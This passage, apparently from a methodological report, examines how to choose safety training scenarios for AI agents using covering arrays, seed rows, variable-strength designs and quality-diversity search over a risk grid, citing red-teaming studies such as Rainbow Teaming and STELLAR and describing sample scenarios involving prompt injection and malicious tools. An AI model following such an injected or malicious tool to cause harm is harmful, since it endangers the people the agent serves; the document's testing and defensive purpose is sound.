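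Both papers come from the team behind ACTS, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Speed hardly matters for a grid as small as the one in the worked example, but it may matter for a developer who adds axes for failure modes, tools and workplaces.

### How rules change the smallest size

The rules reduced the worked grid's minimum from 165 rows to 145, but adding rules can also make an array larger. Serra and colleagues show both effects with on/off settings. Suppose an agent has three safeguards, and no two may be off at the same time. A pairwise array for three on/off axes normally needs four rows, but this rule reduces that to three because the array doesn't have to cover the forbidden pairs. Each of the three rows has a different safeguard off.

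The grid may also include an unrelated on/off setting, such as whether the agent has internet access. Each safeguard must then be off in at least one row with internet access and at least one without. No row can have two safeguards off, so the array needs 3 × 2 = 6 rows. If a row could have more than one safeguard off, five would be enough.

To see how often forbidden pairs raise or lower the minimum number of rows, Serra and colleagues generated 300 random problems with 10 to 50 on/off axes and 1 to 80 forbidden pairs. Among the problems they could solve exactly, one to ten forbidden pairs generally raised the minimum, while twenty or more sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it. For 76 problems, including all those with 80 forbidden pairs, a preliminary check proved that no valid array exists.

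ACTS still returned an array for each of those 76 problems. A developer should therefore run a separate script that checks every row of a tool's output against the rules and counts the permitted pairs. For the worked grid, the script only has to check a few hundred rows and 367 pairs.

Serra and colleagues also tested methods for finding the smallest array. Their exact methods use integer programming, which searches for the best solution among whole-number choices, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. A faster approximate method matched the size of every array the exact methods found and solved more than twice as many problems as either of the two main exact methods. The arrays it found were never larger than those from AETG, ACTS and four other methods, but it sometimes ran out of time on problems that another method solved. Compared with the strongest of those six, it found a smaller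 array nine times but failed to finish 13 times.

These results don't apply directly to a risk grid, whose axes have more than two levels. A developer also doesn't need the smallest possible array. If a tool returns 150 rows for the pruned worked grid, where the lower limit is 145, the array has at most five more rows than necessary, and a few extra scenarios do no harm.

### Most cells never appear

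A pairwise array guarantees that every permitted pair of levels appears together in at least one row. It doesn't guarantee that any given three levels appear together, or that a pair appears more than once. The original 165-row array contains 660 of the grid's 1,710 combinations of three levels. Even at strength 3, the arrays for the pruned grid omit most whole cells.

| Array for the pruned grid | Rows | Share of the 2,030 cells | Worst cells, out of 145 |
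|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 2 | 145 | 7% | 10 |
| Strength 3 | 725 | 36% | 48 |
| Full crossing | 2,030 | 100% | 145 |

In the repaired pairwise array, a malicious user causes catastrophic harm in two rows and irreversible harm in three others, but never harm that is both. The array also has no row that combines catastrophic and irreversible harm for direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, an ambiguous sender or a compromised plugin. It still has complete pairwise coverage, because every pair of values appears in at least one row.

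The developer could have included more of the worst cells without adding rows. In the ten rows that were catastrophic and reversible, the repair replaced "reversible" with "partly reversible". Replacing it with "irreversible" would have produced an equally valid array of 145 rows with 20 worst cells, and those cells would have covered every source except the compromised plugin. A tool that only counts pairs would score the two arrays the same.

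A strength-3 array guarantees that each source and each harm type appears at least once with "catastrophic and irreversible". Its 725 rows would fit into a budget of 1,000 scenarios and leave 275 for cells the developer wants to add. But the array would leave out 97 of the 145 worst cells.

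## Whether pairwise coverage works for AI agents

Software testers accept covering arrays that omit most cells because known failures usually depend on only one or two settings. If a web server crashes whenever compression is on and a file name is too long, its other settings don't matter, and every pairwise array that includes these two settings has a row that causes the crash. An AI agent may fail in more complicated ways, and a training scenario has to do more than a software test does.

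### How many conditions a software failure needs

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system for scientific data and counted how many conditions each failure required. For example, a microwave oven that fails only when the power is on "high" and the timer is at 20 minutes requires two. *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing* (Kuhn and Reilly, 2002) had earlier done the same for the Apache web server and the Mozilla browser. The table shows the cumulative share of failures by number of conditions. The NASA percentages come from *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, 2008).

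| Software | Reports reviewed | One condition | At most two | At most three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache web server | 171 | 42% | 70% | 89% |
| Mozilla browser | 194 | 29% | 76% | 95% |
| NASA data system | 329 | 67% | 93% | 98% |

No failure in the three systems needed more than six conditions. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of settings would have exposed 97% of the faults. The most complex fault needed four conditions, so a pairwise array would probably miss it. According to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, that fault occurred only after 31 days, and only if a demand dose had been given, the pump time hadn't been changed and the battery was charged.

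Disasters don't necessarily need unusual combinations of conditions. Kuhn and colleagues mention that the Ariane 5 rocket's software failed because the rocket flew with a higher horizontal velocity than its predecessor, and that a single zero in a database field disabled the warship USS Yorktown. This is probably the best argument for using pairwise arrays on agents. An agent that believes every tool description will also do so when little is at stake, so a scenario with minor harm can reveal a weakness that would be catastrophic elsewhere.

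Pairwise testing did worse on two other systems. NASA's Remote Agent planned a spacecraft's operations without human help, which makes it the closest of these programs to an AI agent. Testing all pairs found over 80% of certain bugs in its planning software but only about half of those in its engine and interface. The second was part of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and researchers had written 41 versions of it with deliberate faults. Testing all pairs exposed 53% of these faults, and finding all of them required testing combinations of up to five settings.

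The counts from real bug reports may also make failures look simpler than they are. Kuhn and Reilly point out that the reports don't describe how thoroughly people tested the software, so the bugs they found may be the easiest ones to find. The web server reports could instead make failures look more complex, because they often listed whole configurations, including settings that may have had nothing to do with the failure. For medical devices, 233 of the 342 recalls didn't contain enough information to count the conditions.

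NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* proposes covering all combinations of four to six factors, rather than only pairs, and says that even this can't guarantee finding every defect. NIST's older page, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the underlying evidence "certainly not conclusive".

A covering array of strength 4 would not shrink the worked grid, because the grid has only four axes and the array would have to include every combination. With the 21 failure modes as a fifth axis, strength 4 would need at least 21 × 15 × 11 × 5 = 17,325 rows. Covering arrays reduce testing most when a system has many more variables than it takes to cause a failure. A control system with 20 sensors, each with ten possible values, has 10²⁰ combinations, but 180 tests can cover all its pairs. A risk grid has few axes with many levels, so it benefits much less.

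### Pairwise arrays against random tests

Some testers think pairwise testing is overrated. Bach and Schroeder (2006) subtitled their paper *Pairwise Testing* "a best practice that isn't." Bach likes combinatorial testing and objects mainly to the hype around the pairwise version.

One reason to doubt pairwise coverage is that random tests may find nearly as many faults. Ghandehari, Czerwonka and colleagues (2014) note that earlier comparisons conflicted, so they ran both methods on the Siemens suite, a standard set of programs for comparing testing methods. They measured how much of the code each method reached and how many faults it found.

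An example helps explain how such comparisons can disagree. For a system with ten settings of four values each, the 2008 article by Kuhn and colleagues reports that an array covers every combination of three settings in 151 tests, while random testing needs about 914. But 151 random tests would already cover about 91% of the combinations, so the two suites would find noticeably different numbers of faults only if many faults depended on the other 9%.

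Suppose an agent has one weakness and fails whenever certain levels occur together. To show where an array helps, the table applies the same calculation to the worked grid. It gives the chance that at least one of 165 scenarios combines those levels, for the full grid's pairwise array and for random draws.

| Levels that trigger the failure | Pairwise array | Random draws |
|---|---|---|
| One risk source | 100% | over 99.9% |
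| A risk source and a severity level | 100% | 89% |
| A risk source and a harm type | 100% | 63% |
| A risk source, a harm type and a severity level | 20% | 18% |
| One exact cell | 6.7% | 6.5% |

The array is clearly better when the failure depends on exactly two levels, especially if both come from long axes. The difference is barely noticeable when the failure depends on one level or three. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about pairwise testing only because their programs had different kinds of faults.

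### What tests on AI models have found

No published experiment seems to use a covering array to choose safety training data for agents. The closest evidence comes from three studies that tested finished models. Two of these studies compared covering arrays with random selection.

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) asked four models questions about images. They combined five kinds of image distortion, such as blur, with five kinds of text distortion, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. This gave 5 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 400 combinations for each of 1,500 questions. Because they tested every combination, they could work out which failures any smaller selection would have missed.

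Many failures appeared only when distortions were combined. In one case, the model Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when only the image was slightly blurred and when only the question contained misread characters, but it answered "brown" when both distortions were present. The model answered 540 questions correctly without distortions and under each distortion alone. It got 28.7% of these wrong under at least one combination, although it failed only about 0.5% of the tests that combined distortions. Even among the questions it also answered correctly under all 25 combinations at full strength, it got 14% wrong under a milder combination.

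This design closely matches the worked grid. It has four axes, and the smallest pairwise array contains 25 of the 400 combinations, or one in 16, compared with one in 15 for the worked grid. The next table shows the share of vulnerable questions that each strategy found with 25 tests per question.

| Model | Random | Pairwise array | Strongest distortions first | Order learned from other models |
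|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 46% | 51% | 61% | 66% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40% | 55% | 68% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 43% | 53% | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL | 44% | 57% | 68% | 80% |

Pairwise arrays beat random selection by 6 to 15 percentage points but still missed more than 40% of the vulnerable questions. The way Wan and Wang handled duplicates may have helped the arrays. Distortions often left an input unchanged, so only 58% of the planned inputs were distinct. They skipped the duplicates, and when an array ran out of rows, they filled the remaining places with the strongest distortions, which was a better strategy anyway.

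For every model, testing the strongest distortions first found more failures than even the best of the 64 pairwise arrays. A strong distortion makes a question harder to read, whereas severity only measures how bad the outcome would be, so this result doesn't show that catastrophic scenarios are the best way to find an agent's weaknesses. An agent may find it easier to recognise the danger in an order to switch off a hospital's ventilators than in a slightly altered invoice. Developers still have good reasons to include the most severe cells.

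The last column is more useful. Wan and Wang ranked the combinations by how often they had made other models fail on different images. A developer with records of earlier agents could rank cells the same way, although the ranking would favour known weaknesses and be little help in finding new ones.

*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) found less benefit from coverage. The study sent six language models, from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-5-Chat, harmful requests that varied in features such as topic, politeness, slang and persuasion technique. It compared four ways of choosing these features: picking them at random, covering combinations of four features, working through a table of feature combinations (a method called ASTRAL), and the study's own evolutionary search. The search starts with random requests, scores the answers for safety, then recombines and alters the requests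 that led to the least safe answers.

In six two-hour runs per model, random and four-way testing found similar numbers of failures. On average, the evolutionary search had a failure rate 2.2 times that of the best alternative. It also found more failures in two car navigation assistants than random and four-way testing did.

A method that finds more failures doesn't necessarily find more kinds of failure. The researchers grouped similar failures and measured what share of the groups each method reached. Random and four-way testing were within two percentage points of each other on all six models. The evolutionary search reached fewer groups than either on four models, including Mistral 7B, where it reached 82% and random testing reached 92%. It did slightly better than both on GPT-5-Chat, the model that failed least often. A training set built by such a search could contain hundreds of variants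 of one weakness and neglect others.

Another language model judged the answers, so these results depend on its accuracy. On 1,000 labelled examples, its F1 score was 0.79. F1 penalizes both false alarms and missed cases, and a perfect judge would score 1.

The two studies may disagree about coverage because they turned combinations into inputs differently. In M3-Test, a program blurred the image or changed the letters by a fixed procedure. In STELLAR, a language model wrote each request from a list of features, and Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes missed the intended ones. If a request doesn't match its row, the array no longer guarantees coverage. This explanation is only a guess, because the studies also differ in the strength of the arrays and in the kind of failure. Scenarios for agents resemble the requests in STELLAR, since a language model usually writes them too.

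*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) tested a model under one or two distortions at a time and used the results to predict its accuracy under three or four. If three distortions separately reduce accuracy to 90%, 80% and 70%, and they act independently, the accuracy under all three should be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4%. Because the effect of one distortion often depends on the others, the researchers trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, on the measured results. Three distortions at six levels each, including "none", give 216 combinations. The researchers measured the 91 with at most two distortions and predicted the other 125.

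On four image tasks and one text task, the reported overall error was below 7%, with 60% to 80% fewer model runs. The error reached 11 percentage points where all three distortions were strong.

A developer couldn't apply this method directly to a risk grid. The grid's axes have no "none" level, so the developer couldn't test a risk source without also including a harm type and a severity. The method also predicts averages over many examples, which can hide failures, as the Qwen2.5-VL result shows. A prediction that is off by a few percentage points would not reveal failures in 0.5% of tests, even if they affected more than a quarter of the questions.

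### From testing a program to training an agent

All of this evidence concerns testing. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) contrasts ordinary programs, which follow explicit rules, with models whose behaviour is probabilistic and learned from data. An agent can therefore handle a scenario well once and badly the next time. If a conventional program passes a test, the tester can conclude that no pair of settings in that row causes a failure by itself. But an agent that fails a scenario in one run out of five will pass a single run 80% of the time, so one pass is only weak evidence for that conclusion. Even with settings that minimise randomness, about 10% of the failures that Wan and Wang recorded for the two Qwen models didn't recur when they reran the same inputs.

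Running each row several times is the direct remedy. Writing up a row in several ways would also give the agent more chances to fail, but the developer couldn't tell whether chance or wording had made the difference. Higher-strength coverage also repeats each pair, but it changes the other levels in the row, so the developer couldn't tell whether chance or those levels had made the difference.

A row of the risk grid can also describe different scenarios. "Malicious tool, physical, minor, irreversible" could be about a kitchen robot, a greenhouse heater or a tattoo appointment, and an agent might fail in only one of them. Software testers face a similar problem when they divide a continuous input into classes and assume that every value in a class has the same effect. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo consider this assumption reasonable in many cases if the classes are appropriate. A level such as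 "physical harm" is much too broad for the assumption to hold.

Writing several versions of each row solves this problem, but running the same text again doesn't. A budget of 1,000 scenarios would allow six versions of each of the 145 rows in the pairwise array for the pruned grid. The 725-row array of strength 3 would provide almost as many scenarios for each pair of source and harm, five instead of six, and would also vary the severity. For training, the larger array is probably the better use of the budget. The developer still needs several versions of one row to find out whether a failure depends on the wording or on the levels.

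A covering array can't cover anything that isn't an axis. Kacker, Kuhn and colleagues (2012) point out in *Combinatorial Testing for Software Used in Metrology* that the choice of factors and settings limits which faults testers can find. The worked grid omits an important factor, the order of events. A warning can prevent a deletion only if it arrives first, yet scenarios with the warning before and after the deletion could have the same four labels. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo warn that combinatorial testing may be less effective for software that depends on sequences of events, and every agent trajectory is such a sequence. The developer can add an axis for when the warning arrives, or vary the timing between write-ups.

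The levels of a risk grid are judgements, unlike software settings, which a tester can switch on or off. A developer can plant a malicious tool in a scenario, but three of the four axes (harm type, severity and reversibility) describe what would happen if the agent failed. The software studies counted the conditions that trigger a failure, so their finding doesn't directly apply to these three axes. The potential consequences can still influence the agent if it notices them, for example because a tag marks a file as critical.

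Wrong labels can also undermine the array's guarantee. Suppose generated scenarios matched their intended source and their intended harm 84.7% of the time each, as the students' labels did for ATBench. If the mistakes were independent, about 28% of scenarios would have the wrong source or harm. In the 145-row array, about 41 scenarios would fail to show their intended source-harm pair, and each of those pairs has only one row.

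Repeating a mislabelled scenario repeats the mistake. Writing up each combination several times, or using a stronger array, makes it less likely that a pair is missing altogether, but neither helps if a level is so vague that the writer misunderstands it every time. So someone has to compare the finished scenarios with their labels.

The last difference is probably the most serious for a training set. A tester needs only one failing row to find a faulty line of code, and correcting that line fixes the program for every input that reaches it. One training example may change a model only slightly, and the model may learn the wrong thing from it. In the 165-row array, each pair of source and harm appears with only one severity. For example, physical harm from a malicious tool is always minor. A guard model trained to grade severity on these rows could memorise one grade for each pair, which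 would make it right on every training example but wrong on four fifths of the full grid.

Writing up the same row six times wouldn't prevent this shortcut, because all six write-ups would have the same severity. Strength-3 coverage prevents it, because it includes every permitted pair of source and harm at all five severities. But each combination of source, harm and severity still has only one level of reversibility, so the model could take the same shortcut with reversibility.

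A higher-strength array also doesn't determine how many examples each combination needs, and the Simula results are a reason to write several. Researchers could test whether covering arrays help agents by training copies of one agent on two sets of equal size, one chosen with a covering array and one at random, and then testing both copies on new scenarios from cells that neither set contains.

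## Guaranteeing places for the worst cells

Neither random sampling nor a covering array prioritizes the worst cells, which are the 165 in the worked grid that are both catastrophic and irreversible. The table compares the strategies on the unpruned grid.

| Strategy | Rows | Source-harm pairs covered, out of 165 | Worst cells covered, out of 165 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full crossing | 2,475 | 165 | 165 |
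| Random sample | 165 | about 104 | about 11 |
| Pairwise array | 165 | 165 | 11 |
| Three-way array (strength 3) | 825 | 165 | 55 |

One cell in fifteen is a worst cell, so 165 random draws hit about 11 of them. Each pair of source and harm has a 63% chance of appearing in the 165 draws, so the draws cover about 104 pairs. The pairwise array has 11 rows for every pair of severity and reversibility, so 11 of its rows are worst cells. The three-way array has 165 catastrophic rows, and a third of them (55) are irreversible.

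The pairwise array therefore covers about 60 more source-harm pairs than the random sample but no more worst cells. Pairwise coverage only requires "catastrophic" and "irreversible" to appear together once, with any source and any harm.

Other pairwise arrays of the same length can include many more of the worst cells. Four of each source's 11 rows must go to the lower severities, which takes up 60 of the 165 rows. "Catastrophic" must also appear with the other two levels of reversibility, which takes up at least two more. That leaves at most 103 rows for worst cells, so even the best such array would leave out at least 62 of them.

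### Entering the worst cells first

Software testers solve this problem with seed rows, which are test cases that must appear in the finished list. Microsoft's tool PICT counts every pair in the seed rows as covered and adds only the rows it needs for the remaining pairs (Czerwonka, *Pairwise Testing in Real World*).

For the worked grid, the developer enters all 165 worst cells as seed rows. Together they contain 218 of the 388 pairs.

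| Pair of axes | All pairs | In the seed rows | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and harm | 165 | 165 | 0 |
| Source and severity | 75 | 15 | 60 |
| Source and reversibility | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| Harm and severity | 55 | 11 | 44 |
| Harm and reversibility | 33 | 11 | 22 |
| Severity and reversibility | 15 | 1 | 14 |

The remaining 170 pairs fit into 62 rows:

1. Write one row for each source i with each of the four lower severities s, numbered 0 to 3 as before. Give it the harm (i + s) mod 11 and the reversibility (i + 2s) mod 3. These 60 rows supply all the missing pairs except two.
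2. Write one row that combines "catastrophic" with "reversible" and one that combines it with "partly reversible". The source and harm can be anything.

The finished list has 165 + 60 + 2 = 227 rows, and no shorter list can meet the same requirements. All the seed rows are catastrophic, so none of them pairs a source with a lower severity. Each row can hold only one source-severity pair, so the 60 missing pairs need 60 more rows. None of those rows is catastrophic, so the last two pairs need a row each.

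Seeding the array with the worst cells takes fewer rows than adding them at the end. If the developer built the ordinary pairwise array and then appended the 154 worst cells it lacks, the list would have 319 rows.

The pruning rules of the worked example shorten the list. They leave 145 worst cells to use as seed rows. All 60 pairs of a source and a lower severity are still permitted, but "catastrophic" now only has to appear with "partly reversible", so the minimum is

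145 + 60 + 1 = 206 rows.

A list of this length exists because, at each lower severity, the 11 sources that aren't confined to the coding workspace can each take a different harm type, which covers all 11. The other four sources can take any harm type they're allowed.

Tools may need more rows than this. *On the Completion of Partial Combinatorial Test Suites* (Bombarda and Gargantini, 2025) tested three programs on 50 models of software settings, using seed rows from a fourth program. One of the three, ACTS, always produced a longer list with seeds than without them. That is a reason not to reuse old tests just to save work, but it hardly matters to a developer who needs the seeded cells anyway.

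According to their description of the tools, ACTS and PICT discard any seed row that breaks a rule. A developer who enters all 165 worst cells with the pruning rules switched on will lose 20 of them, as intended. But if someone has also banned "catastrophic and irreversible" by mistake, the tool will discard every seed row and can still produce an array that covers all permitted pairs. The third tool, pMEDICI+, keeps the valid part of a row and fills in the rest, so a catastrophic seed could come back with a lower severity. The developer should check that every seed row is in the output.

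Seed rows are also useful when the grid changes. Czerwonka notes that even a small change to the axes can alter much of an array, and that entering the old rows as seeds prevents this. Suppose the developer adds a sixteenth risk source that can lead to any harm. The grid gains 165 cells before pruning, but with seeding the developer keeps all the finished scenarios and adds only 15 rows, 11 for the new worst cells and four for the lower severities.

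### Higher strength on some axes

A developer can require stronger coverage for the axes that matter most instead of listing dangerous cells. *Upper bounds on the sizes of variable strength covering arrays* (2019) defines a variable-strength covering array as one in which the designer specifies exactly which sets of axes the array must cover. For example, the array could contain every combination of source, severity and reversibility, but only every pair of values for the other axes. Czerwonka recommends this when experience suggests that certain settings together cause more than their share of defects.

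The pairwise array for the worked grid already has strength 3 on harm, severity and reversibility, because each harm type appears with all 15 combinations of severity and reversibility. Pairing each source with all 15 combinations as well takes at least 15 × 5 × 3 = 225 rows. The developer can do this in exactly 225 rows by numbering the combinations from m = 0 to 14 and giving the row for source i and combination m the harm type numbered (i + m) mod 11.

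| Design for the full grid | Rows | Worst cells | Other cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise array | 165 | 11 | 154 |
| Strength 3 on source, severity and reversibility | 225 | 15 | 210 |
| Pairwise array with 165 seed rows | 227 | 165 | 62 |

The seeded array has two more rows than the variable-strength array and contains eleven times as many worst cells. The variable-strength array spreads its rows more widely, which may help if some severity labels are wrong.

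Variable strength needs far fewer rows than seeding when there are too many dangerous cells to list. With the 21 failure modes as a fifth axis, the grid has 21 × 15 × 11 = 3,465 worst cells, and seeding them all takes at least 3,465 rows. A variable-strength array can pair every failure mode, source and harm with "catastrophic and irreversible" in 315 rows, the minimum for any pairwise array on that grid. One such array has a row for each failure mode f and source i, with harm (f + 2i) mod 11 and the combination of severity and reversibility numbered (f + i) mod 15. It contains only 21 of the 3,465 worst cells, so it suits a developer who needs each failure mode, source and harm to appear in some worst cell but doesn't mind which one.

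### Filling empty and weak cells

Seed rows and covering arrays fix the list before anyone writes a scenario or tests an agent. A developer can also fill the grid in steps, using the results so far to choose the cell for the next scenario.

Quality-diversity search, which aims for a collection of items that are individually good and different from one another, offers a model for this. *DéjàQ* (2026), which uses the method to develop training problems for language models, describes a common version called MAP-Elites. The program keeps a table with one place for each cell. It changes an existing item, works out which cell the new item belongs to, and scores it. The new item gets the place if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the item already there.

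*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used such a table to collect prompts that expose unsafe behaviour in language models. Its grid crosses ten risk categories with ten styles of request. The system chooses a target cell before writing a prompt, favouring cells whose current prompt is weak. This keeps the writing model from skipping whole categories and saves effort on cells that already have a good example. The system then adapts a prompt from another cell to the target, and a judge model decides whether to keep the new prompt or the old one.

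The researchers also tried a version that ignored the existing prompts and one that adapted prompts only within their own cell. Both did worse than the full system, so material from one cell seems to help fill another. In a risk grid, a scenario where false tool output causes a wrong payment could be adapted into one where it causes a power cut.

*T-MAP* (2026) applies the method to tool-using agents with a grid of 64 cells. It chooses target cells with equal probability and takes its starting material from cells with strong results. In a risk grid, equal probabilities would give the worst cells only a share proportional to their number, so the developer would still have to reserve places for them.

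These systems keep one item per cell, usually the one that best exposes a failure, but a training set may need several different scenarios per cell for an agent to learn from. Counting scenarios can also be misleading. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which tests whether coding agents go beyond their instructions, points out that near-duplicates make coverage look better than it is, so its generator accepts a scenario only if it differs enough from the existing ones and passes a separate check.

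*ForesightSafety-SAGE* combines guaranteed places with a selection of this kind. For each risk subcategory, experts write seven complete scenarios, and a language model uses them to generate 100 candidates. The procedure removes flawed candidates and keeps 60 that together include the main ways the risk can arise.

In the pruned worked grid, the developer could start with the 206 rows and then write scenarios until each worst cell has three clearly different ones. This takes 145 × 3 + 61 = 496 scenarios, leaving 504 of a budget of 1,000. Some of those can go to cells where the agent still fails.

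Finding those cells requires test runs, which also cost money. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji, 2026) studies how to divide a small number of runs among scenarios. The method builds on Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible failure rates for each scenario. Before each run, it draws one rate from every range and gives priority to scenarios with high draws. A scenario with few runs has a wide range, so it still has a chance of being chosen. Maji also gives each scenario a fixed impact score, so that an irreversible payment counts for more than looking up a record.

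Maji tested the method by replaying 824 recorded runs of 70 airline scenarios. With 50 runs, the method found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a perfect choice of runs would have found, compared with 25% for dividing the runs evenly. The advantage shrank as the number of runs approached the full 824, so the method helps most when testing is too expensive to do many runs. The replay covers only airline work, and the gain may differ for agents that write code or manage a mailbox.

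The developer also has to decide when to stop. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) derived safety rules from existing benchmarks and measured how often newly generated tests exposed unsafe behaviour that the rules didn't cover. In two environments, this rate rose as the number of tests grew from 10 to 100, then gradually levelled off. The researchers conclude that complete coverage can't be achieved, but that additional tests reveal less and less.

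A single curve isn't enough to decide when to stop, though. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) tracks three over 15,000 steps of a MAP-Elites search: how much of the grid is full, how varied the results are, and how good they are on average. A grid can fill up long before its contents stop improving. In a risk grid, the developer should also keep a separate curve for the worst cells, because a search can stop finding anything new elsewhere while some of them are still empty. A flat curve may only mean that the current generator can't produce anything new, so it makes sense to try another model or a human writer before stopping.

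### When a danger has the wrong label

Seed rows guarantee places only for cells the developer has already recognised as catastrophic and irreversible. Impact scores have the same weakness, because a scenario scored too low gets too few runs. The 227-row array contains 62 of the 2,310 cells outside the worst group, or 2.7%. It contains only 15 of the 495 moderate cells, so the cell for a grave danger mistaken for a moderate one is almost certainly missing.

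Suppose a designer thinks of failures in public services as inconveniences and grades them "moderate" even when the damage is irreversible. A scenario in which false data lead an agent to cancel ambulance call-outs would then belong to one of the 15 cells for moderate, irreversible harm to public services, one for each source. The 227-row array omits all 15 because its only row for moderate harm to public services covers reversible harm. The array does have a catastrophic row for public services with each source, but a writer may fill it with a completely different scenario.

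Such mistakes are likely because people disagree even about simpler labels. Samvelyan and colleagues compared judgements of 100 prompts and answers and found that people agreed with one another 83% of the time on whether an answer was unsafe. Agreement on five grades of severity would probably be lower.

Covering more cells reduces the problem without removing it. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, show this with an artificial grid of 576 cells whose severities they knew, on a scale from 0 to 1. A search explored the grid, and the researchers lowered the severity of each cell it reached to 0.017. After the search had covered 96% of the cells, the worst remaining cell still had a severity of 0.62. The average over the whole grid was at most

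0.96 × 0.017 + 0.04 × 0.62 ≈ 0.04.

A developer who reported only the coverage or the average would have missed that cell. Shihab and Afrin prove that the share of covered cells cannot put an upper bound on the severity of the worst uncovered one, since the most severe cell may be among those the search missed.

They also give a condition under which a worst-case guarantee is possible. If every tested case has a severity of at most ε, every possible case lies within a distance r of a tested one, and severity changes by at most L per unit of distance, then no case can be worse than

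ε + L × r.

For agent scenarios, this limit is probably useless. Swapping a soft delete for a hard delete barely changes a scenario's text but can make a loss permanent, so L would have to be very large.

One precaution is to seed the next grade down as well. Adding the 165 cells with severe, irreversible harm raises the minimum in the full grid from 227 rows to 379. This protects against grading an irreversible danger one grade too low, but it would still miss the ambulance scenario, which was graded two grades too low.

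A reserve of cells drawn at random from outside the seeded ones can catch larger mistakes. The table gives the chance that the reserve includes a particular cell, and the chance that it includes at least one of 15 cells affected by the same mistake. Both chances assume that the developer fills the reserve by shuffling the 2,310 other cells and taking the first ones.

| Size of the reserve | One particular cell | At least one of 15 cells |
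|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4% | 49% |
| 500 | 22% | 97% |

The reserve is therefore unlikely to catch an isolated mistake, but it has a good chance of revealing a bad definition that affects a whole group of cells. Random draws can also find kinds of failure that a targeted search misses, as they did in the tests by Sorokin and colleagues.

Including a mislabelled danger doesn't correct its label, so someone who knows the subject should grade the reserve scenarios without seeing the intended severity. If they rate the ambulance scenario as catastrophic, the developer can correct the definition and check the related cells. If they find no such mistake in 100 scenarios, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the other cells would produce one, though 3% of 2,310 cells is still almost 70.

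The reserve adds fewer rows to the total if the developer draws it before completing the array, because its rows also cover pairs. *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays* (2016) analyses this approach of drawing random rows first for a much larger problem, with 54 axes of three levels each and strength 6. It proves that 12,402 random rows plus 760 additional rows are enough, whereas the best array known at the time had 17,197 rows.

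In the worked grid, making the 100 reserve draws before completing the array would cover about 46 of the 60 missing pairs of source and lower severity. Completing the array would then take roughly 15 more rows instead of 62, for a total of about 280 rows instead of 327.

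## Checking which cells survive scenario generation

A list of rows shows only which cells are planned. A cell counts as covered once the finished set contains an accepted scenario that shows all four of the cell's levels. Some scenarios fail the quality checks and leave their cells empty, and others pass even though they belong in a different cell from the one they were written for.

### One cell from plan to finished scenario

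For the worst cell, "malicious tool, physical, catastrophic, irreversible", a developer might picture a hospital agent that checks infusion pumps, which feed drugs into patients' veins. The agent uses a tool that is supposed to only read the pumps' settings, but the tool secretly raises the dose limit. The agent overlooks the record of the change, and patients die.

The planner model can produce a scenario that doesn't fit this cell before any dialogue is written. If none of the tools it receives can reach a medical device, it may instead use a tool that delays a maintenance report, which changes the harm to "function and opportunity". It may also add a nurse who notices the problem in time, so that nobody dies.

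The next models write the messages and tool results. One of them may put a false reading into the pump data instead of having the tool change the limit. This changes the source to "corrupted tool feedback", a neighbouring level. Another may have the agent notice the change and raise the alarm, which produces a safe trajectory where the plan required an unsafe one.

Quality control in *AgentDoG* then begins with fixed rules. The turns must be complete and in order, every tool must exist, its arguments must be readable and have the right types, and no step may be missing or duplicated. The rules don't depend on how dangerous the scenario is, but a longer scenario has more places to break them. If each tool call has a 5% chance of an error, 81% of scenarios with four calls pass, but only 54% of those with twelve. A scenario in which a disaster builds up slowly probably needs more calls than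 one in which a password leaks.

Rules and a language-model judge then compare the trajectory with its planned labels. The channel through which the danger enters, the way the agent goes wrong, and the resulting harm must all match the plan. In an unsafe trajectory, the steps after the danger appears must also contain visible evidence of the failure, such as an unauthorised tool call or trust in unverified data.

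That last requirement is hard to meet in the worst cells, because the patients would die hours after the final tool call. AgentDoG accepts a harm that hasn't happened yet if the path to it is clear. A developer should keep this exception, since a judge that requires the deaths to be shown would reject nearly every scenario of this kind. The developer also has to add checks for severity and reversibility, which AgentDoG's three axes don't include.

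### What a 52% pass rate does to a covering array

AgentDoG's checks keep about 52% of the generated trajectories. The rejected ones mostly have incomplete turns, unreadable tool arguments, content that doesn't match the labels, or an incoherent story.

Suppose a developer writes one scenario for each row of the 165-row pairwise array, and each scenario has a 52% chance of passing. About 79 rows would fail. Each pair of source and harm appears in only one row, so about 79 of those pairs would be lost. Pairs that appear in several rows are more likely to remain, because they are lost only if all of their rows fail.

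| Pair of axes | Pairs planned | Rows per pair | Pairs lost on average | Share still present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source and harm | 165 | 1 | 79.2 | 52% |
| Source and severity | 75 | 2 or 3 | 15.5 | 79% |
| Source and reversibility | 45 | 3 or 4 | 3.3 | 93% |
| Harm and severity | 55 | 3 | 6.1 | 89% |
| Harm and reversibility | 33 | 5 | 0.8 | 97% |
| Severity and reversibility | 15 | 11 | 0.0 | 100% |
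| All | 388 | | 104.9 | 73% |

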